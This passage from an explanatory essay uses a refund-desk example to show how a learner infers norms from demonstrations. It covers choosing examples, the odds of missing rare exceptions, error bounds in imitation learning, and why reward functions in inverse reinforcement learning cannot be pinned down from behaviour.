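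Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, give a sense of how much careful selection can save. They used a program that searches for logical rules that fit all the acceptable examples and none of the unacceptable ones. The program had to learn which material belongs at each level of a tower of blocks, what counts as a tower and where towers may stand.

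| Rule to learn | Sampled examples needed | Hand-picked examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which material goes at each level | 40 | 13 |
| What counts as a tower | 166 | 50 |
| Where towers may stand | 37 | 14 |
| Total | 243 | 77 |

The totals include examples of wrong constructions, and the comparison comes from a single simulated task. A language model has far more prior knowledge than this program, so we can't tell from these figures how many emails a refund desk needs. But choosing examples that each rule out several possibilities cut the total by about two thirds. Similarly, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, found that when small language models judged whether one sentence follows from another, they often did as well with a few examples representing each possible answer as with a larger set.

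The drawback is that the teacher must already know what the learner should learn. Brown and Niekum's algorithm starts from the true reward function, and Borys and Stepanova's examples came from rules they had written themselves. The learner must also be able to represent the relevant feature. If it cannot represent who is asking, no choice of emails will teach it to treat a husband differently from the customer.

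Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes its demonstrations were chosen to teach. For each possible reward function, it compares the demonstrations it received with those a good teacher would have given, and lowers that function's probability if they differ. In a ball-sorting task with well-chosen demonstrations, it learned more efficiently than a standard learner. But if it treated the refund desk's archived replies as examples chosen to teach, it could infer that there is no bereavement waiver, because a good teacher would have shown one.

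### Details that the learner takes for norms

A learner can also mistake an incidental detail of an example for part of the task. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested the language model Claude Sonnet 4 on 42 precisely described slide-editing tasks, with and without recorded demonstrations. The demonstrations helped with three tasks that the model usually failed without them. But on two others, it succeeded without a demonstration and failed with one, because the recording contained coordinates or colours that didn't match the task.

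The detail may also be a pattern that runs through the examples. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 examples of sentences labelled as positive or negative. They then replaced them with equally correct examples that used negation, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", labelled negative. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 98.2% to 66.0% accuracy on ordinary sentences. Replacing examples with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy only mildly, so distraction doesn't explain the fall. The researchers think the models may have taken the reversal of meaning as part of the task. The largest models in two recent families, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, were almost unaffected.

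An example that closely resembles a new case can make performance worse. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models (which write out their thinking before they answer) high-quality worked solutions to similar problems. On a maths competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. In one case, the worked example forbade choosing two adjacent items, while the new problem forbade only choosing three chairs in a row. The model applied the stricter rule from the example.

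Those models are also well behind current ones, but the remedy is still useful. Wang and colleagues had the model compare the example with the new problem, write down which lessons carried over, and then solve the problem without seeing the example's reasoning. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 48% with this method, up from 34% without examples.

Other researchers clean up the example before the learner uses it. *Work2Skill* (2026) turns recordings of people using a computer into reusable instructions. Coordinates show where someone clicked but not what the button does, so the system also records information about the controls. It then replaces details specific to one occasion with general descriptions but keeps the procedure's rules and checks. *UI-Mate* (2026) treats the demonstration as a prior and overrides it when it conflicts with the current screen. Xing and colleagues found that grouping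 recorded steps under named subgoals helped when the task description was vague. The pass rate was 90.7% with subgoals, 86.0% with a plain list of the same steps and 76.7% with no demonstration, though only the difference between subgoals and no demonstration was statistically significant.

The strongest current models have less trouble applying demonstrated rules to new cases. In *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents watched recordings of people using a computer under made-up rules, such as an unusual filing convention. On 13 easy tasks, four weaker models succeeded 84.6% of the time when the test repeated the recorded situation, but only 46.2% when the items were new, because they largely repeated the actions they saw. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stayed above 85% in both tests.

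Models learned rules visible in the finished result, such as the order of items, equally well from a recording and from a written description. They still learned better from the description when the rule concerned which items to select, which label to give each one, or which procedure to follow. Most of the refund desk's missing norms are of this second kind.

### Choosing five better emails for the refund desk

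The company can do by hand roughly what Brown and Niekum's algorithm does. It should start by listing wrong rules that fit the current replies, such as "everyone pays the fee" or "the money goes wherever the customer asks". A language model could suggest more if asked for as many different explanations of the five replies as it can find. Then the company can look for emails where following the wrong rule would lead to a different reply than following the right one.

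| The customer's email | The expert's reply | Wrong rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels a flight because of a clash at work | Refunds the fare, less the fee, to the card that paid | Customers with a good reason don't pay the fee |
| Has broken an ankle and cancels a flight | Sends good wishes; refunds the fare, less the fee, to the card that paid | Any misfortune earns a waiver |
| Cancels a flight because her brother has died | Sends condolences; refunds the whole fare to the card that paid | Everyone pays the fee |
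| Cancels a flight and asks for the refund to go to her sister's account | Explains that it can only go to the card that paid; refunds the fare there, less the fee | The money goes wherever the customer asks |
| Asks whether his wife was on Friday's flight | Declines to say whether she travelled | The desk answers any question about a booking |

This set also has only five emails, but it excludes several wrong rules that the original five left open. It omits the hotel email, which adds little. The company might keep the coach trip email as a sixth because it shows how to refund one seat of two.

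The first four customers all cancel flights so that the type of booking can't explain the different replies. If the bereaved customer had been the only one to cancel a cruise, the learner could have inferred that cruises carry no fee. The company should check the replies for similar coincidences, such as an apology that appears only when the agent refuses something. Details that don't matter, such as the length of the reply, should vary independently of the outcome. Several ambiguities will remain. For example, the last email could mean that the desk refuses husbands but not employers.

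Two or three agents should answer each email without seeing each other's replies. If they agree, the company can use the clearest reply. If they don't, someone with authority over the desk should decide.

The new set also misrepresents the desk's work. One of the five emails is about a bereavement, compared with about one in fifty in reality, and two of the five replies refuse a request. A learner that takes the set as typical might waive the fee too readily or become suspicious of ordinary customers. The company can tell a language model that learns from its prompt that these emails were chosen to show unusual cases, or add plenty of ordinary emails if it is fine-tuning the model. Either way, it should test the learner on unseen emails, including routine ones.

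## How many examples it takes for a rare exception to appear

Simple probability shows how likely the refund desk's original five emails were to miss the bereavement waiver, and how many emails the company would have to copy out before a rare exception turned up by chance.

Let *p* be the share of emails to which an exception applies. The probability that it doesn't apply to a randomly chosen email is 1 − *p*. If the emails are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the probability that it applies to none of *n* emails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bereavements make up 2% of the desk's emails, so the chance that none of five emails would involve one was 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

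| How often the exception applies | Chance that 5 examples miss it | Chance that 50 examples miss it | Examples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 90% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 95% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 2,995 |

The last column is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. Medical researchers use the same formula to plan trials. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin*, on a treatment for bronchitis, assumed that 6% of patients would have an adverse reaction and calculated a sample size of 48.4 patients.

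Seeing an exception once may not be enough, because a single waived fee could look like a favour or a mistake. The company would need 473 emails for a 95% chance of seeing at least two cases of an exception that occurs in 1% of emails. Even at 1%, a desk that answers 200 emails a day would get about two such customers daily.

Most desks also have more than one exception. Suppose there are ten, each applying to a different 2% of emails. Five examples would show about one of the ten on average, and fifty would show about six. The 149 examples that give a 95% chance of seeing any particular exception give only a 60% chance of seeing all ten. Raising the chance of seeing all ten to 95% takes about 260 examples.

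### What the company can conclude from seeing no exception

Now suppose the company reads 300 of the agent's replies and finds that the agent deducted the fee every time. The same formula, solved for *p* instead of *n*, gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here the limit is 1%. If waivers applied to more than 1% of emails, a run of 300 without one would have had less than a 5% chance.

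Drug safety researchers rely on it when a trial turns up no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases shows only that the side effect is probably rarer than the limit, not that the drug is harmless. Likewise, the company can be 95% confident that waivers apply to fewer than 1% of emails, but not that the agent never grants them.

With five emails the conclusion is far weaker. The shortcut is unreliable for samples below about 30, but the exact calculation gives a limit of 45%. So five replies that all deduct the fee could come from a desk that waives it for nearly half its customers.

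The limit also applies only to the kind of email that the company sampled. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that researchers can apply the rule to subgroups such as age bands, using the subgroup's size as *n*. If only 30 of the 300 emails were about cruises, waivers could still apply to as many as 10% of cruise cancellations. Somebody also has to read the replies closely enough to spot an exception, and a reply that just says "your refund is on its way" doesn't show whether the agent waived the fee.

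### Missing mass

The company may care more about how often the learner will meet something new than about any one exception. Statisticians call the total probability of everything absent from a sample its missing mass. If there are ten exceptions and each applies to 2% of emails, then after five examples, an average of about 18% of future emails would involve an exception the learner had not seen. After fifty examples, the average would be about 7%.

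That calculation requires knowing how common each exception is, which the company usually won't. But it can use the sample alone to estimate the missing mass, which is the share of future cases whose type doesn't appear in the sample. Good and Turing developed the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) gives the estimate as the number of types that appear exactly once divided by the size of the sample. Types seen only once nearly went unseen, so a sample with many of them has probably missed others. If the company sorts 200 archived emails by type and 14 types appear only once, it should expect about 14/200, or 7%, of future emails to be of a type missing from the sample.

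The estimate depends heavily on how the company sorts the emails. It is 100% if the company counts each of the original five as its own type, and zero if it counts them all as "customer wants money back". The company therefore needs to separate emails that might call for different replies, but it must already know some of the norms to tell which ones might.

Small samples are also unpredictable. A bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that for 1,000 emails, the chance that the missing mass exceeds its average by ten percentage points or more is below 1 in 20,000. For five emails, the same bound guarantees only that the chance is below 95%.

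### When the task has several steps

So far each email has needed a single reply. A learner that handles the whole case might look up the booking, check the payment, work out the refund, send it and then write to the customer. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, worked out how much a learner that copies an expert can expect to lose on tasks like this:

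expected loss ≲ |S|H² / N

The loss is the expert's average total reward minus the learner's, where each step is worth at most 1. |S| is the number of distinct situations possible in the task, H is the number of steps, and N is the number of complete demonstrations. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The |S|/N part comes from the missing mass. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, a learner that copies the expert makes no mistakes in situations it has seen. A situation that arises with probability *p* is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so it contributes *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ to the average missing mass. That product is largest when *p* is about 1/N, where it is less than half of 1/N. Adding up all the situations gives at most |S|/N. After 50 demonstrations, the learner makes the most mistakes on exceptions that apply about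 2% of the time, because much more common ones have probably appeared already and much rarer ones seldom come up.

The bound grows with the square of H, the number of steps in the task, because each step is another chance to meet an unseen situation and a mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the bound, while doubling the number of demonstrations halves it. For a single reply, H is 1, so only the missing mass remains.

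Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that on some tasks no learner can do better, even if it can consult the expert while learning. In their worst case, one wrong action leads to a dead end where the learner earns nothing more. At a refund desk, sending money to a thief is a bit like that, but most mistakes are less final. A learner that knows in advance what each action leads to can do better, with a loss that grows with H to the power of 1.5.

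The biggest later improvement came from Foster and colleagues in 2024. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), they replaced |S|H² with H log|Π| for experts who always act the same way in the same situation, where Π is the set of policies the learner chooses between. The number of situations no longer appears in the formula because a learner that generalises doesn't have to see each one. If it has learned that the fee applies to both flights and hotels, it doesn't need a separate demonstration for ferries.

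This guarantee assumes that the expert's policy is one of the policies the learner can choose. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that when it isn't, errors can again build up over longer tasks. At the refund desk, this could happen if the agent reads phone call notes that the learner cannot see. The result also covers language models, because learning to predict the next word of a text is a form of behaviour cloning. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) similarly suggest that errors grow with task length more because of a mismatch between expert and learner than because of a shortage of data.

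Robots face a worse problem. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions can vary smoothly, as steering angles do, the error of simple learners can grow exponentially with the task's length, even in a system where small disturbances die away by themselves. Copying works much better if the expert's demonstrations are spread out enough instead of all following nearly the same path.

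These guarantees all concern averages, which can hide a rare exception. A learner that always deducts the fee gives the right reply to 98% of the desk's emails, but it gets every email from a bereaved customer wrong.

### Why experts' records are worse than random samples

The calculations above assume that each demonstration is an independent draw from the situations the learner will face, which is rarely true of real records. After an airline strike, 300 consecutive emails might all concern the same cancelled flights and reveal little more than ten would. Difficult emails may also go to a supervisor and never enter the agent's records.

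Skilled experts also avoid trouble, so their records contain few examples of recovering from it. Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem with ALVINN, a self-driving system that copied human drivers. He explained in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the driver stayed in the middle of the road, so the system got no examples of steering back from the edge.

He solved this by shifting and rotating each camera image by computer to make 14 more, in which the van appeared out of position, and working out the steering that would bring it back. He also kept a store of 200 images. New images replaced old ones with similar steering directions, so that a long straight stretch would not crowd out the bends.

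A good refund agent might similarly tell customers early on that the money can only go back to the card that paid. Perhaps one in 200 then asks for the money to go to another account. The company would need 598 of this agent's cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such request. A learner who words this more vaguely might get the request every week.

### How small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations

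The learner's own mistakes make this worse because they can lead it into situations the expert didn't show. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, explained that this is why errors can grow with the square of the task's length in the worst case. Suppose the learner has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step in situations like those the expert showed. If it recovers immediately each time, a 20-step case will contain an average of 0.2 wrong steps. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 2. For a 40-step case, the averages are 0.4 and about 7.

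The learner's first mistake at the refund desk might be a small one, such as asking a customer where she would like her money sent, which the agent never does. If she replies with her sister's account details, the learner has to answer an email that the agent's wording would have prevented.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner attempts the task, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the examples so far. After several rounds, the examples include the situations that the learner's mistakes tend to produce.

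The benefit of consulting the expert, as DAgger does, depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, the loss grows only in proportion to the task's length. Recovery is impossible in the dead ends that Rajaraman and colleagues constructed, so consulting the expert doesn't improve the worst case. DAgger should therefore help more with a confusing reply, which the agent can correct in the next email, than with a payment already sent to a thief.

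Another option is to let the learner stop. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that even unlimited demonstrations cannot determine what an expert would do in situations the demonstrations never include. Their learner follows one policy that fits the demonstrations, checks it against a few others that fit equally well, and stops as soon as any of them disagrees. When a widow writes in, "always deduct the fee" and "deduct the fee except after a death" lead to different replies, so the learner would pass her email to a person. This works only if someone has included the second policy among the possibilities. The method also needs records of the situations an expert meets in the new setting, but not of what the expert did there.

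### Sampling by type of situation

The company can avoid most of the waiting by choosing examples by type instead of taking emails as they come. If it knows the ten exceptions that each apply to 2% of emails, it can look up two examples of each, for a total of 20 emails. If it picked emails at random, it would need about 260 for a good chance of covering every exception at least once. The company still has to choose informative examples within each type. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly suggests collecting data under new conditions once further repetitions add little.

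Pomerleau used this approach for rare events on the road. A typical four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, so the system could drive erratically when one appeared. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1992), he described modelling the appearance of such events and adding them to the training images. A system trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles on its own, at up to 55 miles an hour.

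But Pomerleau had to know that passing cars were missing before he could add them. The company can search its archive for "funeral" once someone has mentioned bereavements, but it cannot search for a type of email that nobody has thought of. Interviews with the agents will supply some types, and the company should also spend some time reading random emails to find others, adding each new type to the list. If many types have still appeared only once, it should keep reading.

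Even a complete search of the archive has limits, because acceptable replies never directly display a prohibition, however many of them the company collects.

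## Which goals fit the same examples

Suppose the learner could read every reply the refund desk's best agent will ever write, including replies to the rarest emails. A learner that copies would then know what to do as long as the desk's work stayed the same. A learner that tries to infer the agent's aim would still have to choose among many aims that all lead to the same replies. Researchers have worked out which aims these are and what further evidence can distinguish them.

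### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of a task with several steps is the Markov decision process. A state *s* is a situation, such as an email and the customer's booking and payment records. An action *a* is something the agent can do in that state, such as refunding the card or asking a question. The transition probability T(s′|s, a) is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, such as one where the refund has bounced. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

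The reward function R scores each step, and the policy is now written as π(a|s), the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it comes one step later and as 8.1 two steps later. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward someone following a policy can expect from that state on, and an optimal policy makes this as large as possible.

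Ng and Russell (2000) gave inverse reinforcement learning its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and recognized that the problem has too many solutions. The most extreme is a reward of zero for everything. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the refund agent's.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no amount of observation can rule out this solution, because someone who cared about nothing could happen to write these replies. Practical algorithms therefore add a preference among rewards. Ng and Russell's, for instance, favours rewards under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible way to choose, but the engineer supplies the preference, and the data do not support it over others.

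### Two goals for the refund desk

If we ignore the fee, a refund might take three days to reach the card used for the payment and five days to reach any other account, because someone has to type in that account's details. One possible reward function penalises only using the wrong account, and another penalises only delay.

| | Card that paid | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Days until the money arrives | 3 | 5 |
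| Account reward: −10 for any account except the one that paid | 0 | −10 |
| Delay reward: −1 for each day | −3 | −5 |

The card is the best choice under both rewards in the four emails where the agent makes a refund. In the fifth, the agent had made the same choice a week earlier. The five replies give no evidence for one reward over the other.

If the bank speeds up transfers so that money reaches another account in one day while the card still takes three, the account reward is still higher for the card. But the delay reward is now higher for the other account (−1 versus −3), so a learner that had settled on the delay reward would start sending refunds wherever they arrive soonest.

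The agent may care about both avoiding delay and using the right account. Suppose each day of delay carries a penalty of 1 and using the wrong account carries a penalty of *w*. At the old speeds, the card is the better choice if 3 < 5 + *w*, which holds for any *w* above −2, so the five replies fit even a small bonus for using the wrong account. At the new speeds, the card is better only if 3 < 1 + *w*, so an agent who still uses the card must have a *w* above 2.

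Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm collects inequalities of this kind, and this one came from a change at the bank. A thousand more refunds at the old speeds would only have repeated the first inequality. If the card took 30 days and the agent still used it, *w* would have to be above 29. No such delay can show that the agent would use the card however long the customer had to wait, so examples of this kind can't distinguish a prohibition from a large penalty.

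### Potential shaping

Reward functions can also fit the same behaviour because they hand out the reward at different moments. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave the standard recipe in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, with zero for states in which the task is over. Then change the reward for each step like this:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

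The optimal policies stay the same. To test this on a small case, suppose the agent can check a booking before paying or pay at once. The potentials are 5 for a new email, 20 for a checked booking and 0 for a closed case, and γ is 0.9.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Check the booking | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 12 |
| Pay after checking | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Pay without checking | 6 | 6 + 0 − 5 = 1 |
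| Total for checking first | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 12 + 0.9 × (−10) = 3 |
| Total for paying at once | 6 | 1 |

Checking first scores 2 higher under both rewards. Both totals have fallen by 5, which is the potential of a new email. Every other potential cancels because the formula adds it when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves.

Someone who read the shaped reward as a description of the agent would conclude that it enjoys checking bookings and hates making payments to customers. Seeing more of the agent's replies would not correct this mistake, because the agent would behave the same with or without those feelings.

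Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also harmless because it only changes the units. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change beyond these two kinds may change the optimal policy. Within a single environment, many more changes are safe. At the old payment speeds, for example, *w* could take any value above −2.

### Experts who don't always do the same thing

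An agent who always takes the best action reveals which action is best, but not by how much. Variation in an agent's choices could reveal more. If the agent nearly always checks bookings but chooses evenly between two greetings, checking presumably matters more than which greeting it uses.

A common way to model this is entropy regularisation. Entropy measures how varied a policy's choices are, and the model assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy. The expert then takes every action some of the time, and better ones more often:

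π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

Q(s, a) is the total the expert can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and V(s) now includes the entropy bonus. In the example above, checking first is worth 2 more than paying at once. If λ is 1, the odds of checking are e² to 1, so the agent checks about 88% of the time. A learner that knew λ could infer the gap of 2 from the 88%. But the shaped reward has the same gap, so it also predicts 88%.

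Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that fits such an expert. Choose any numbers v(s) at all as the values of the states. Exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum is over all possible next states. With values of 8.13 for a new email and 10 for a checked booking, the formula gives the original reward for checking, −1. With values of 3.13 and −10, it gives the shaped reward, 12.

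A desk with 100 situations and four possible actions in each has 400 rewards to find. The policy provides only three independent numbers per situation, because the four action probabilities must add up to 1. Those 300 numbers leave 100 undetermined, one for each situation.

Behaviour reveals how good an action is overall, including its consequences, but not how much of that value comes from the action itself. The refund agent may refuse to pay another account because doing so is wrong, or because doing so has led to angry phone calls. Both explanations predict the same replies as long as the agent is the one who has to answer those calls.

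If a reply had no consequences, the last term of the formula would vanish and the policy would determine how much better one reply to an email is than another. Cao and colleagues note that one popular family of methods tacitly makes a similar assumption by treating the demonstrator as short-sighted. The formula also requires every action to have a nonzero probability, because it takes the logarithm of that probability. The logarithm is undefined for an action the agent never takes, such as using another account.

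### What other kinds of data leave open

Besides using demonstrations, the company could learn about the goal by asking the agent to score whole cases or to say which of two cases went better. Developers similarly train language models on people's comparisons of answers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what demonstrations, scores and comparisons would each leave open about the goal, even with unlimited data.

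| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any reward that makes the same actions best |
| How often a noisy expert takes each action in each state | Potential shaping; moving reward between an action's possible outcomes |
| Recordings of a noisy expert at work | The same, plus any reward in situations that cannot come up |
| Noisy judgements of which of two whole cases went better | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential; any reward in situations that cannot come up |
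| Noisy judgements between any two fragments of cases | Only the rewards for impossible events |

A noisy expert or judge here makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to an exact formula. The frequency of these mistakes shows how far apart the fragments are as well as their order, which is all a judge who never erred would reveal. The last row looks better than it is because it depends on the judge's errors following the formula and on the learner seeing the same pair judged many times.

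In practice the company will have far less data than this, so the table lists the minimum ambiguity that can remain. Five replies leave open everything in the relevant row and much more. Five million would resolve only the ambiguity that the row doesn't list.

Whether this matters depends on how the company uses the reward. If it only wants the best policy for the same desk, it can use any reward that fits, because the ambiguity left by most of these sources doesn't affect which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues make an exception for error-free comparisons, because these give only the order of outcomes, which isn't enough to identify the best policy when an action's result depends on chance.

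Moving the learner to a new environment is much riskier. Suppose that 10% of card refunds bounce because the card has expired. One reward function gives 0 whether or not the refund arrives, and another gives +1 when it arrives and −9 when it bounces. Both average 0, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so a learner that only watches the agent's choices cannot tell them apart. If the bounce rate then rises to 20%, the first still averages 0 but the second averages −1. If the second function's rewards were +100 and −900 instead, its average would fall to −100, and if they were −100 and +900, it would rise to +100.

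Skalse and colleagues proved in general that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the expected reward could be anything. The result assumes that the reward can vary with the outcome of an action. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, nobody can move reward between outcomes, though potential shaping is still possible.

### Watching experts in different circumstances

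The bank's faster transfers separated the two refund goals because they changed the agent's circumstances but not its aims. Cao and colleagues proved that two sets of circumstances are often enough. If two experts share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant. That constant does not affect behaviour in the endless tasks these papers study.

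The circumstances have to differ enough, which Cao and colleagues express as a condition on two functions of the state, w₁ and w₂. For every state and action, let

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) w₂(s′)

The pair of environments is good enough if this equation can hold only when at least one of the two functions is constant. Each side of the equation is a way of reshuffling reward that one expert's behaviour would not reveal. The condition rules out any reshuffling that would go undetected in both environments, apart from adding a constant.

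Comparing people with different discount factors is roughly like comparing a permanent employee with a temp who leaves on Friday. The temp has little reason to fear next month's complaints, so if both refuse to pay other accounts, fear of complaints can't fully explain why.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a form of the condition that a computer can check. The test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side for each action, then stacks the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states and the rank is the number of independent columns. If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked in the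 same way, must have rank |S| − 1, which means that the actions must lead to sufficiently different places.

In simulations on a grid of 100 cells, changing either the discount factor or the randomness of the movements was enough to recover the true reward up to a constant. Real transition probabilities are harder to work with because people have to estimate them, and a small error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a margin that the estimates must exceed.

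They also found that no number of experts is enough in one common situation, when part of the state changes regardless of what the expert does. For the refund desk, the weather and airline strikes are examples. An agent may much prefer quiet weeks to strike weeks but can't cause either, so the preference never shows in the replies.

Often nobody needs to know about such preferences. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition for inferring a reward that works in a particular new environment, whether or not it is the true one. The condition holds when watching another expert in the new environment would not narrow the possible rewards any further. They tested this on a grid with 400 states where wind pushed the traveller. No number of experts could reveal the true reward there, but once the learner had seen four experts, each with a different wind pattern, the reward it inferred also gave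 the right policy under new patterns.

Listing the features that the reward may depend on can help further. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, observing two experts left the reward ambiguous, because the firm's productivity partly changed by itself. Once the researchers specified that the reward combined sales, existing capital and new investment, observing the same two experts was enough to determine it exactly. The refund desk could draw up a similar list, but it would have to include every feature that matters, such as customers' privacy.

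All of these results require the experts to share one reward function. If two desks follow different norms about what to tell a husband, there may be no single reward function that fits both desks' replies.

### Letting the learner choose the circumstances

A learner could do better still by choosing the circumstances itself. Amin and Singh set aside two kinds of ambiguity that no experiment can remove, the zero reward and the choice of units, and then asked how quickly experiments could remove the rest.

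In one example, a person in a maze always takes the shortest route to a cell X, which happens to pass through another cell, Y. X may be the only rewarding cell, or Y may be worth a little as well. Moving the walls shows that Y is also rewarding. Another maze shows that the person prefers Y when X is at least 11 steps away and Y is at most four.

If the learner can set any transition probabilities, it can find the best state by repeatedly pairing off the candidates and having the expert choose one from each pair, which eliminates half of them each round. It finds the worst state in the same way. Then it has the expert choose between each of the other states and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the expert is nearly indifferent.

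The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 1% of the range between the worst and the best, about 27 environments would be enough. But the expert has to act optimally in every environment, and the learner has to see what the expert would do in all 1,000 states of each one.

Amin and Singh also tested a weaker learner, which could only add or remove walls in a grid of 100 cells. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts got some cell's reward wrong by more than 5. After 25 mazes that the learner chose to be informative, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 at best after 25 random mazes.

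The refund desk can't move its customers about like this, but it can make up emails. To find out how much the wrong account matters, someone could ask the agent whether another account would be acceptable if a card refund took 30 days. If the answer is yes, they can try 15. If the answer is still no at a year, the company should probably write the norm down as a prohibition and stop trying to weigh it against delay.

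Amin, Jiang and Singh later studied a learner that performs a series of tasks for someone and receives a demonstration whenever its choice surprises that person. This is closer to how a new employee learns from corrections. But it depends on the person noticing the surprising choice, and the first one may already be a harmful mistake, such as paying a thief.

### Telling goals from mistakes

The results so far assume that the expert pursues the goal well, or at least makes mistakes in a known pattern. Real experts forget things, misread emails and get tired. To allow for this, a learner could try to infer the expert's weaknesses along with their goals.

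Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns that reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify both. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

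This leaves some odd explanations of the refund agent's record. The agent might care about nothing and write these replies regardless. It might want to write exactly these replies, each for its own sake, and be perfectly competent. Or it might want to cheat customers at every opportunity, but be incompetent in a way that always gets them their refunds. Watching the agent in more circumstances can't rule out these explanations, because each can also fit whatever the agent does there. A learner that adopted the last explanation and pursued that goal competently would cheat customers at every opportunity.

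Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the first two odd ones contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest. A program can turn the sensible explanation into the incompetent cheat by flipping two signs, so those two are about equally simple.

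They also conjecture, based on informal arguments, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the odd ones. A realistic account of a person's biases needs a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to include that difference. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

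Critics of this part of the argument say that the simplest program for predicting a person may work by representing the person's real goals and habits, in which case the sensible explanation would add almost no complexity. They also worry that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain what they see by combining laws with starting conditions. Someone could construct equally silly combinations of these, yet a preference for simplicity seems to serve physics well.

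These objections to the conjecture are fair, but they don't make simplicity a complete answer. Even if the sensible explanation is as simple as the odd ones, the learner needs some other reason to choose it.

People can infer each other's goals, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative, and observation alone can't supply them. Hart's boy in church relied on a similar assumption when he took his father to be showing respect and not just cooling his head.

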